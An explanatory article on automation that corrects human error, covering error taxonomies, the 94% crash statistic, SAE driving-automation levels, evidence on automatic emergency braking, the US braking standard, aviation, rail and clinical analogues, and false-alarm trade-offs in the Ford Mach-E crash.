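# Automation that corrects human error, and who stays in the loop

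## Human error, automation and the control loop

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Some of it corrects human error. A car brakes when its driver has not, a train stops itself after running a red signal, and a hospital infusion pump blocks a dose above a set limit. Other automation does the work continuously while a person supervises, as when a car steers itself along a motorway and the driver watches the road. The same car often does both, but the driver's job differs a good deal between the two.

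A human error is an action or omission that differs from what the person intended or from what the situation required. A driver can therefore do what she meant to do and still make an error.

### The control loop

Engineers describe a person or machine in charge of a process as part of a control loop with four stages: sensing the situation, judging it, acting, and checking the result. The loop then repeats. Suppose a driver doing 108 km/h (30 metres per second) comes over a rise and finds a stationary queue 150 metres ahead. She sees the brake lights and judges that the traffic has stopped, not just slowed. She presses the brake, watches how fast the gap is still shrinking, and presses harder if she has to.

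At a steady speed she would reach the queue in five seconds. This time to collision is the distance to the object ahead divided by the closing speed. If she needs one second to react, and the car then slows by 8 metres per second every second, she stops in about 86 metres. If she first looks at a phone for two seconds, she has 90 metres left, which is just enough. After three seconds she has only 60, and she hits the queue at more than 70 km/h.

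The phone breaks the loop at the sensing stage, but the loop can break at any stage. The driver might mistake the queue for moving traffic, press the wrong pedal, or brake too gently and then look away. People are tolerable controllers only because they check their results, which lets them correct most small misjudgements of brake pressure on the next pass, before anyone would think of them as errors. A machine can help with a single stage, as a warning light does with sensing, or it can run a whole loop itself.

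### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The usual vocabulary for human error comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who became interested in the subject after an error he made while making tea in the early 1970s. According to Darby (2014), in *Error Messages*, Reason's cat howled for food, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. He decided that the error was not random. Both tasks were habits that took little thought, the cat had caught his attention at the critical moment, and the teapot, like the cat's bowl, was something to put things into.

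Reason sorts errors by whether the plan was sound and whether the action followed it. In a slip, the plan is sound but the action is wrong, as when a driver means to brake but presses the accelerator. In a lapse, she forgets a step, such as looking over her shoulder before changing lanes. In a mistake, she does what she planned but the plan was wrong, as when she turns across oncoming traffic through a gap that is too short. Reason adds that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips, because it is not always obvious what the right plan would have been. Violations are a separate category, defined as deliberate departures from a rule. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, says they are usually well-meant and committed by people trying to get a job done.

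A machine in the car has no access to the driver's plan. It measures speed, distance, lane position and pedal movements, and somebody has to decide what those measurements imply about the driver. De Winter, Wieringa and colleagues (2007), in *Violations and errors during simulation-based driver training*, faced this problem because they wanted a simulator's software instructor to respond differently to errors and to violations. In their example, traffic law treats driving through a red light as a violation, even if the driver never saw the light. A single manoeuvre can also contain both an error and a violation.

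They analysed the simulator records of 520 learners at Dutch driving schools. The simulator had marked each task against fixed thresholds, recording a failure when, for example, a learner followed less than one second behind the car ahead or drove more than 5 km/h too fast. The failures formed two clusters. Speeding went together with short following distances, and poor lane-keeping went together with faults such as using the wrong pedal or gear. But the two clusters accounted for only 11.9% of the variation in the learners' failures, which is enough to say something about learners as a group but far too little to explain why a particular driver ran a red light.

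A machine can therefore detect that a driver has done something wrong, but seldom whether it was a slip, a lapse, a mistake or a violation. It can detect a press of the wrong pedal at once if the road ahead is blocked. It can detect a lapse only if the software has a record of the step that was due, such as signalling before a lane change. A mistaken turn across traffic looks like any other turn until the oncoming car is close. Violations are easy to detect when the rule is a number, such as a speed limit, though the driver's intention remains a guess.

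Why a driver is closing too fast on a queue matters little to a system that only has to brake. It matters more for the behavior that braking doesn't correct, since a driver who habitually follows too closely still does so after the car has braked for her once. In *Normal behavior and traffic safety*, Stradling, Parker and colleagues review questionnaire studies in which British drivers' scores for violations, such as speeding and tailgating, were associated with their crashes over three years, both past and future.

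### Designing the person's job and the machine together

Each kind of failure has its own remedy. HSE advises that training does little to prevent slips, because skilled people make them while doing familiar tasks, and that improving the design of the equipment works better. Training does help prevent mistakes. Preventing violations requires practical rules, with the reasons explained.

Human-system integration is the engineering discipline that designs the person's task, the machine, the procedures and the training together. It draws on the science of human factors, which the Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a British evidence review, defines as concerned with "interactions among humans and other elements of a system". Before anything has gone wrong, designers list the errors that could do serious harm, look for whatever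 makes them more likely, such as distraction, time pressure or a confusing layout, and then change the task or the equipment if they can. HSE also warns designers against assuming, for example, that an operator will always be present, notice the problem and act immediately.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, give an example of a poor fit between equipment and the work it is meant to support. Anaesthetic teams had received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. Before each operation, they had to plug in the cables in a certain way, label and zero every channel, and open a particular window so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen. The equipment worked because they had developed a procedure that its designers had not supplied.

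How to divide the work in the first place is an old question, known as function allocation. The classic answer dates from 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control. It contained a list of eleven statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce. People, according to the list, are better at:

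- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgment

Machines are better at:

- responding quickly and applying great force smoothly
- repetitive routine work
- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
- deduction and computation
- doing many things at once

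In their list, Fitts and his co-authors compared people only with "present-day machines", and they added that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. They were right to be cautious, because a car that brakes for a pedestrian in its camera image is perceiving patterns, which the list assigns to people.

A deeper criticism than the dated entries is that the list, read literally, treats a job as a set of separate tasks, so that giving one to a machine leaves the rest unchanged. Several researchers call this the "substitution myth". Sidney Dekker and David Woods argue that automating a task creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the car ahead, is an example. It operates the pedals for the driver, but it also gives her the new task of judging whether the system has detected a stationary queue and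 will brake.

In the list's defence, de Winter and Dodou argue that it was never a recipe for design. They regard it as a theory of what gets automated, and as a theory it does well: where machines outperform people, the work tends to go to machines. This seems right, and it leaves the objection standing, because a good prediction of which tasks will go to the machine says little about the job that remains. (The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that this remaining job is often the harder one.)

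### What the 94% figure measures

Human error is often said to cause about 94% of crashes. The figure comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page summary by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It is based on crashes investigated between July 2005 and December 2007 for NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008). Researchers monitored police and ambulance radio and tried to reach each crash before the police had cleared it. They interviewed drivers and witnesses and inspected the vehicles and the road. The survey included only crashes that happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, to which an ambulance was sent, and in which at least one car or other light vehicle needed towing. The sample contained about 5,470 crashes, representing about 2.19 million nationwide.

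For each crash the researchers normally chose a single "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent and often the last failure in the chain leading up to it. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%. It was unknown in the other 2%. Among the drivers' reasons, 41% were failures of recognition, such as inattention, and 33% were bad decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions. Poor execution, such as overcorrecting, made up 11%. The researchers classed another 7% as non-performance errors, of which falling asleep was the most common.

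The last event before a crash is not its only cause, and NHTSA states that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". In one of the survey's cases, for example, a pickup truck spun on a wet uphill curve while overtaking. Its rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left, less than a millimetre. The researchers noted the tyres and the rain as associated factors, and coded the critical reason as the driver's decision to go too fast for the conditions. Better tyres might have prevented the crash just as well as a lower speed.

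Another driver turned left across an oncoming car that headlight glare had partly hidden from her. Her critical reason was a misjudged gap, again a driver's decision. A third drove straight past a stop sign that leaves and branches completely covered, and the researchers blamed the sign. Both women failed to see something that was obscured, but only the left-turn crash counts towards the 94%, and it is hard to find a principle that separates the two cases. NHTSA concedes that the choice of a single reason "can be subjective".

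The small share for vehicles may also be too low, because the researchers mostly inspected vehicles by eye and from the outside. They could see a bald tyre but not a worn part inside the brakes. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) criticises organisations that repeat the 94% figure without the regulator's caveat. Testimony to the Maine legislature, filed together with NHTSA's summary, restated it as 94% of accidents "caused by drivers" and argued that vehicle inspections do nothing for safety, which a survey that did not inspect vehicles in detail cannot support.

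The survey also has a larger gap that better coding would not close, because it contains only crashes. It has no record of the driver who slowed down when a child's ball rolled out, or of the one who braked for somebody else's mistake. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, quotes the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who called reliability "a dynamic non-event". People keep a system safe by constantly adjusting to it, and when they succeed there is nothing to report.

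Suppose drivers face a million hazards in a year and avoid crashing in all but 100, and investigators attribute 94 of those 100 crashes to driver error. If a machine that never tires or looks away replaced the drivers but mishandled one hazard in 5,000, human error would fall to zero and crashes would double to 200. The 94% is the share of crashes in which a driver's failure was the last event leading to the crash. It does not measure how likely drivers are to fail or what share of crashes replacing them would prevent.

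The survey is still useful for guiding the development of crash-avoidance technology, which is what Congress intended it to do. If two in five of the drivers' critical reasons are failures to notice something in time, a sensor that continuously monitors the road could address many of these failures.

### Levels of driving automation

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard vocabulary for how much of the driving a car does, and sets out six levels. It is published by SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. In the table, "fallback" means handling the situation when the automation fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was built for.

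| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 2 | Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 3 | Conditional automation | System | System | Person, when asked | Set conditions |
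| 4 | High automation | System | System | System | Set conditions |
| 5 | Full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

The most important change in the driver's role comes between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but it cannot recognise some events, so the driver must watch the road the whole time and step in without waiting for a request. At Level 3 the driver need not supervise, but must be ready to take over when the system asks and to react to an obvious breakdown, such as a broken suspension. The two levels can look identical from the driver's seat because the wheel turns by itself in both, but the driver may stop watching the road only at Level 3.

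The level of driving automation describes how the system is designed, not how the driver behaves. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control. She still has the role of driver, even while she neglects it. A system also does not move up a level by getting better at its job. The Department for Transport notes that people describe newer systems as "Level 2+" or "Level 2++", but that these labels are not in the taxonomy and blur what the driver has to do. Some of these systems can start a manoeuvre on their own, but the driver remains fully responsible throughout.

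Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when the driver brakes too lightly or not at all, has no SAE level of driving automation, and neither do electronic stability control and lane-keeping assistance. SAE International excludes these systems because they intervene only briefly during a hazard and do not drive on a sustained basis, so the driver's role stays the same. A car at any level may have them, which is one reason people group them with driving automation as "advanced driver assistance", a term SAE considers too broad for a technical document.

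A crash-avoidance system such as AEB runs a second control loop alongside the driver's. The driver still senses, judges, acts and checks, and the system acts only if she has not slowed the car in time. Partial automation takes over the acting and part of the sensing and judging, and leaves the driver to check the machine's work. Evidence that crash-avoidance systems prevent crashes is therefore not evidence about whether partial automation does.

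## Systems that catch human mistakes, and how well they work

Systems that correct a driver's mistakes differ in how much they leave to her. Some only give her information. Others warn her, add to what she is doing, or act when she does not. A few make the mistake impossible. The table applies these five levels to two common errors.

| What the system does | Speeding | Running into the car ahead |
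|---|---|---|
| Informs | The dashboard shows the limit | The dashboard shows the following distance |
| Warns | A chime sounds above the limit | Forward collision warning |
| Adds to the driver's action | The accelerator pushes back against her foot | The car brakes harder when she brakes too gently |
| Acts in her place | Cruise control slows the car to the limit | The car brakes when she does not |
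| Makes the error impossible | A limiter holds the car at the limit | None |

The last cell is empty because a driver who is free to choose her speed and distance can always get too close to stop.

Information and warnings help only if the driver is awake, notices them and does the right thing in the time left. Automatic braking doesn't require the driver to act, but it can do more harm when it is wrong, because an unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway could cause a crash, while an unnecessary chime is only a nuisance.

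Systems that warn the driver and also brake prevent many more crashes than systems that only warn. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found in 2017 that forward collision warning alone reduced rear-end crashes by 27%, while warning combined with automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduced them by 50%.

### How automatic emergency braking works

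Most automatic emergency braking (AEB) systems sense the road with a radar, a camera or both. The radar measures how far away an object is and how fast the gap is closing. It detects moving vehicles well but is poor at telling a stopped car from a road sign or a bridge. The camera helps to identify the object and the lane it is in. If a car has both sensors, software combines their measurements, which is called sensor fusion. The software estimates whether the object is in the car's path and, if so, calculates the time to collision. As that time runs down, the system first warns the driver and then brakes.

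A system can require stronger evidence to brake than to warn the driver. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes such a system in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. Its radar alone can trigger a warning about a moving object, but the system brakes only when radar and camera together give high confidence that there is a hazard.

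The car's stopping distance determines how early the system must reach that confidence. A car travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. Dividing by *v* gives *v*/2*a*, the shortest time to collision at which braking can still prevent a crash with a stationary object. For the driver in the earlier example, travelling at 30 metres per second and slowing by 8 metres per second every second, this is 1.9 seconds, or 56 metres from the queue. At half the speed, it is 0.9 seconds, or 14 metres. Doubling the speed therefore means the system must recognise the same stopped car from four times as far away, when it is much smaller in the camera image.

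This is a large part of why stationary vehicles on fast roads are difficult for these systems. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current radar-and-camera systems to brake for one at highway speed in the dark. In a fatal 2024 crash in Philadelphia, a Mach-E's sensors detected the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact.

Braking that starts too late to prevent a crash can still make it much less serious. The NTSB gives the example of a car braking at 1 g, about the most a modern car can manage on a dry, level road. To stop from 62 mph (100 km/h), the car has to start braking at least 146 feet (45 metres) before the obstacle. If it is doing 74 mph (119 km/h) and starts braking at the same point, it hits the obstacle at about 39 mph (63 km/h).

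The 12 mph of extra speed at the start becomes 39 mph at the end because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, and the brakes remove about the same amount of energy over the same distance in both cars. The faster car's remaining speed is therefore roughly the square root of 74² minus 62², which is the square root of 1,632, or about 40 mph.

The effect on injuries is even larger. According to a study of US crash data that the NTSB cites, the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at an impact speed of 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. The example assumes that the system can do the difficult task of recognising the obstacle at 146 feet even at the higher speed.

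### Evidence from 98 million cars

The largest set of data on how AEB performs in traffic comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the regulator NHTSA share records and MITRE, a non-profit research company, analyzes them. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* (2025) matched nine manufacturers' equipment lists for 98 million cars from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 states. This produced a dataset of 7.7 million vehicles that had been in crashes.

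The records do not include how far each car had travelled, so MITRE could not calculate crashes per mile. Instead, it used the number of times another vehicle had hit each group of cars from behind as a substitute for mileage. AEB should do little to prevent those crashes, and they should happen more often to cars that spend more time in traffic. For example, if cars without AEB hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with AEB do so only 51 times for every 100, AEB has reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49%.

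That was the study's result after adjustments for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit. The reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. Comparing model years needed care because new cars also crash less for other reasons, and nearly all of them have AEB, which leaves few without it for comparison. MITRE subtracted an estimate of the model-year effect for cars from 2020 onwards. PARTS also found that AEB worked better in lighter vehicles, by about 4% for every 1,000 pounds.

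PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025) used the same data to look at injuries. The table gives the reductions it reported. Lane keeping steers the car back when it drifts, and lane centring steers continuously. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| System | Type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
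|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Front-to-rear | 49.1% | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| Pedestrian AEB | With pedestrians, cyclists and similar | 8.5% | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Lane departure warning alone | Leaving the road | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. |
| Warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road | 5.3% | 9.2% | n.s. |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Leaving the road | 4.4% | 10.6% | 12% |

For pedestrian AEB, "all crashes" means all those with at least a possible injury, because police reports miss many of the others.

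AEB prevents a smaller share of the worst crashes than of moderate ones. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB is not designed to handle. The estimate for these crashes is also less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 36.2% to 46.9%. Fatal crashes were too few to analyse separately, so the study does not show how many deaths AEB prevents.

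The result for pedestrians and cyclists is disappointing. In January PARTS had put the reduction at 9%, its first statistically significant finding of an effect, and the confidence interval in the later study runs from 3.6% to 13.2%. An IIHS study in 2022 found that pedestrian crashes fell by about a quarter, but it found no benefit on unlit roads at night. The two studies used different cars and methods, and it isn't clear which is more accurate. By either estimate, the systems reduce pedestrian crashes much less than collisions with cars, which they halve.

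As with collision warnings, a lane warning alone does little, and intervention does more. But drivers often switch lane systems off, and PARTS had data only on which systems the factory had installed, not on whether they were in use. Its figures may therefore understate the effect of lane keeping when it is on.

Also, police rather than doctors judged the injuries. And if cars with AEB have fewer serious crashes on record, the study can't show whether the brakes prevented crashes entirely or made them minor, which would still be a large improvement for road users.

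### The US standard for AEB

In May 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that will require AEB on all new cars and other light vehicles. The rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, usually shortened to FMVSS 127. Carmakers had mostly fitted AEB voluntarily by then, so the main change is in how well it has to work. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which amended the rule that November, sets out the main requirements:

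- The car must warn the driver by sound and light, and brake by itself, when a collision is imminent. This applies between 10 and 145 km/h (6 and 90 mph) for a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h (6 and 45 mph) for a pedestrian.
- On the test track, at speeds of up to 100 km/h (62 mph), it must not touch the dummy car or pedestrian at all.
- It must pass two tests for braking without cause.
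- It must detect its own malfunctions, including a blocked sensor, and tell the driver.
- It may not have a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off.

Some of the tests are run in the dark. Between 62 and 90 mph, the system must brake for a vehicle ahead, but the rule doesn't specify how much it must slow the car before impact. The NTSB's car was going 74 mph, which is within this range.

Carmakers objected most strongly to the ban on any contact. They asked NHTSA to allow light contact at up to 10 km/h, or to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs. Their trade association pointed out that only one of the 2023 models NHTSA tested could avoid contact at every speed and in every scenario, and even that car failed some runs of the hardest test. NHTSA replied that this car cost less than the market average and had not been designed to meet the standard. It also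 cited an IIHS test at 70 km/h with a stationary target, in which the share of vehicles that avoided the target on every run rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years.

Two years later, on 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for most manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency's press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, refers to preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the change "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

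The extension is only a proposal, despite the wording of the press release. The public has 60 days from its official publication to comment, and as of early December 2026 the 2029 deadline is still the law. A court challenge to the rule is also unresolved. The court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the government reviewed the rule, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an article by the US law firm Nelson Mullins.

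NHTSA estimates that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year, according to another law firm, Bowman and Brooke. That is slightly less than 1% of the 40,901 people killed on US roads in 2023. The share is small partly because most new cars already have some form of AEB, and partly because AEB does not address many kinds of fatal crash, such as leaving the road or colliding at a junction.

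### A fighter aircraft, a railway and a clinic

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has to recognise a hazard that could appear anywhere and look like almost anything. Systems that correct human error in other fields sometimes have an easier task.

In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, focused on a target, or unconscious from the forces of a tight turn. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to pull up now, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path is about to meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot, who can override the system at any time.

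In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona fainted in a hard turn, and his F-16's automatic recovery system pulled the aircraft out of a supersonic dive. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16, credits the system with saving at least ten aircraft and eleven pilots. These figures have no control group, but there is little doubt that an unconscious pilot seconds from the ground would otherwise have crashed.

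The railway equivalent in the United States is positive train control. Congress required it after a 2008 collision in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, when a commuter train driver who had been texting passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. A computer on board tracks the train's position and receives signals, speed limits and the state of the track by radio. It uses this information to calculate how much distance the train needs to slow down or stop. It warns the driver first, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond in time.

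Positive train control is designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering sections where people are working, and trains running through switches in the wrong position. By the end of 2020, the railways had it working on all of the roughly 57,500 route miles where the law required it. The NTSB has counted 154 accidents over about five decades, with more than 300 deaths, that the system could have prevented. This count is a retrospective judgement, not a measured reduction in accidents. The system does not protect people on the tracks or at most level crossings, who make up the great majority of those killed on US railways.

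For both systems, the right answer is defined in advance, because the mountain is on the map and the signal is red. A clinician's mistakes are harder to define, and the machine usually only gives a warning. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that checks the electronic record while the clinician fills it in. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for something worth a look and red for a possible serious error. The clinician has to look at a red alert but can reject the advice.

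In a 2025 study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, about half of the clinicians had the tool. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. At first, clinicians left many of the red alerts unresolved, and they resolved more only after Penda began to coach them and track how they used the tool. The share of patients who said they felt better afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a real benefit could be hard to detect with that measure. But the reviewers were judging records that the tool had helped to write, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care.

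### Partial automation

AEB, the F-16 system and positive train control intervene when something is about to go wrong. Partial automation works continuously, so it could in principle do better by preventing dangerous situations from developing. A car that always keeps a reasonable distance seldom needs emergency braking. Some studies of adaptive cruise control find that drivers who use it keep longer gaps and brake hard less often.

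In the IIHS study *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) tested whether partial automation reduces crashes. She compared cars with partial automation to similar cars with only crash-avoidance systems, using police reports from 17 states and mileage estimates from odometer readings. The cars were Nissan Rogues from model years 2017–2019 and BMWs from 2013–2017. She looked first at motorways, where drivers use partial automation most, and at the crashes it would be most likely to prevent.

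The BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes than those with only lane departure warning and prevention, but the difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 32% fewer to 17% more). She did not analyse the BMWs' rear-end crashes because the cars with partial automation also had a better version of AEB, and she could not have separated the two effects.

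The Nissan results looked more promising. On motorways, Rogues with partial automation and AEB had 26% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with AEB alone, and the difference in lane-departure crashes was about as large. Both results were borderline statistically significant.

Cicchino then ran the same comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Drivers seldom use partial automation there, and at those speeds Nissan's lane centring works only behind another vehicle. If the automation had caused the difference, the gap should have mostly disappeared on these roads, but it grew to 43% fewer rear-end crashes. Something else about these cars or their owners must have contributed.

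Headlights are one possible explanation for the difference in lane-departure crashes between Rogues with partial automation and those without. IIHS rated the Rogue's available headlights anywhere from poor to acceptable, and the data did not include which ones each car had. The difference was larger in the dark than in daylight, as one would expect if cars with partial automation tended to have better headlights. The system was also optional, and people who pay for it may drive differently from people who do not.

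Another possible explanation is that owners of cars with partial automation had fewer crashes on slow roads because they did more of their driving on motorways. Cicchino had each group's total mileage but not how much of it was on motorways. If these owners did a larger share of their driving there, their crash rate per motorway mile would have been lower than it appeared, and the study would have understated the benefit. The comparison on slow roads therefore shows that the two groups differed, but not that partial automation is useless. Cicchino appropriately concludes only that there is "no convincing evidence" that it prevents crashes.

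The systems she studied are now old, but later results are much the same. In the PARTS injury study, which includes cars up to model year 2023, adding lane centring to lane keeping made no clear difference to how often cars left the road. Cicchino also cites a 2022 study of General Motors cars with Super Cruise, a hands-free system, which found no meaningful difference in crash risk on motorways. All such studies are limited by the fact that many owners hardly use the systems they have bought. In another study of Super Cruise, drivers never used it in 28% of the cars that had it.

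Manufacturers can get around that problem, since they know when their systems are on. Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with its Autopilot system in the third quarter of 2025, against one for every 993,000 miles driven in Teslas without it. Part of this sixfold difference comes from road type, because drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which are safer to begin with. Cicchino notes that interstate highways carried 26% of US traffic in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes, so a mile on an interstate had less than a third of the crash risk of a mile elsewhere. A system that drove as well as its owner, but only on interstates, would appear to make driving about three times safer.

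The transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's earlier figures for road type and found that the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than the company had reported. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because drivers tend to use partial automation less on difficult stretches such as sharp curves. A driver is also supposed to supervise the system whenever it is on, so the crash rate reflects the performance of both the driver and the system.

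Even a very good system could reduce total crashes only modestly. According to Cicchino, only 6% of police-reported crashes in the US in 2021 were rear-end or unintentional lane-departure crashes on interstates, and AEB and lane keeping already prevent some of those.

### Do drivers use up the safety gain?

An old objection to safety equipment is that people respond to it by taking more risks, which is known as risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that US car safety rules had not reduced road deaths overall, because better-protected drivers drove more dangerously and killed more pedestrians. In a 1980s experiment in Munich, only some of a company's taxis were fitted with anti-lock brakes. The two groups had about the same number of crashes, and observers rated the driving in the taxis with anti-lock brakes as riskier, without knowing which taxis had them.

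The 49% in the PARTS studies already reflects any extra crashes caused by drivers following more closely because they trusted AEB to stop the car. Risk compensation could still have escaped notice in two ways.

The first involves how PARTS measured exposure, which was by counting crashes in which other cars ran into the driver's car. A driver who relies on AEB might brake later and harder and so be hit more often, which would make AEB look better than it is. Cicchino measured exposure in miles instead, and found that Rogues with AEB alone had 49% fewer rear-end crashes on motorways than Rogues without it. The two methods agree closely, so this effect is unlikely to be large.

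The second is that drivers might take their extra risks elsewhere, for example by going faster and running off the road, which a study of rear-end crashes would miss. As a rough check, Cicchino describes two analyses of insurance claims for damage to the insured driver's own car, which cover crashes of all types. These claims were 7% less frequent for BMWs with AEB than for those without, and hardly differed for Nissans. If AEB were leading drivers into other kinds of crash, the claims should have increased.

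AEB may differ from the Munich taxis' brakes partly because most drivers rarely experience it. A taxi driver can feel anti-lock brakes working on every wet day and learn how much later he can brake. AEB may not intervene for years, which gives a driver little to adapt to. Partial automation is much more like the taxis' brakes, since drivers see what it can do on every trip. Several of the studies Cicchino reviews found that drivers using it looked away from the road for longer and did other things more often than when driving themselves.

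## When the machine should act: false alarms and missed hazards

An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system may go for years without an emergency, but on every trip its sensors pick up parked cars, road signs, bridges and people on the pavement, nearly all of them harmless. The software has to pick out the rare object that the car is about to hit, and its designers can't prevent it from sometimes getting this wrong. But they have a good deal of control over whether it tends to brake needlessly or miss real hazards.

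### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements about uncertain evidence, distinguishes four outcomes. Here "acts" can mean either warning or braking.

| | Real hazard | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The machine acts | Hit | False alarm |
| The machine does nothing | Miss | Correct rejection |

In effect, the software scores each object on how likely it is to be a hazard, and the machine acts when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold means the machine misses fewer hazards but raises more false alarms. To reduce both errors, designers need better evidence, such as data from a second sensor, or software that makes better use of the existing evidence.

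How many of the alarms are true also depends on how common hazards are. Let *p* be the share of detected objects that are real hazards, *h* the share of hazards the machine reacts to, and *f* the share of harmless objects it reacts to. Then:

share of alarms that are true = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When hazards are rare, even an accurate system can be wrong most of the times it acts. Suppose 1 in 10,000 detected objects is a real hazard, and the system catches 99% of hazards and wrongly reacts to 0.1% of harmless objects. Out of a million objects, it will catch 99 of the 100 hazards and react to about 1,000 harmless objects. Only 99 of its roughly 1,100 reactions, or 9%, are justified, even though it classifies 99.9% of objects correctly.

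Suppose the system uses a stricter threshold, so that it catches 90% of the hazards and reacts to only 0.001% of the harmless objects. About 90 of every 100 reactions are then justified, but the system misses ten hazards per million objects instead of one.

The better setting depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a false alarm does harm *F*, a miss does harm *M* and correct outcomes do no harm, the machine should act whenever the probability of a real hazard is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). Suppose the harm of a crash is 1,000, that of a needless emergency stop is 100 and that of a needless chime is 1. The car should brake when the probability of a crash is above about 9%, but sound the chime when it is above about 0.1%. A warning system can therefore be well designed even if most of its warnings are false, as long as people keep responding to them.

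### Stationary cars above 65 mph

Ford had to make this kind of choice for the 2022 Mustang Mach-E. It designed the car's adaptive cruise control so that above 65 mph (105 km/h) it does not slow down for stationary vehicles, even ones the sensors have detected. According to the NTSB, a vehicle counts as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving, so the restriction does not cover a car they have tracked to a stop.

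Ford was concerned that the software would mistake signs, overpasses or bridge abutments for stopped cars, and that sudden braking without cause would affect surrounding traffic. At higher speeds the system has to pick out objects from further away, where it is more likely to select the wrong one. The base rate also matters because drivers on a motorway pass far more signs and bridges than cars stopped in their lane. Ford in effect set the threshold for stationary objects so high that the system never responds to them, which eliminates these false alarms but also means that it misses every stationary car.

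AEB still works above 65 mph, but it requires high confidence before it brakes. The cruise control is part of BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, which allows hands-free driving at up to 80 mph on certain motorways. With the driver's hands off the wheel, a Mach-E travelling at between 65 and 80 mph could therefore steer itself towards a stopped car and not slow down unless AEB intervened.

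In February 2024 a Mach-E in this mode hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Another car had swerved around the Honda moments earlier. Neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked. The NTSB gave the Mach-E driver's distraction and over-reliance on the automation as the probable cause, and the automation's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. Even without the 65 mph restriction, the cruise control might not have braked, because it would still have had to recognise the Honda at night.

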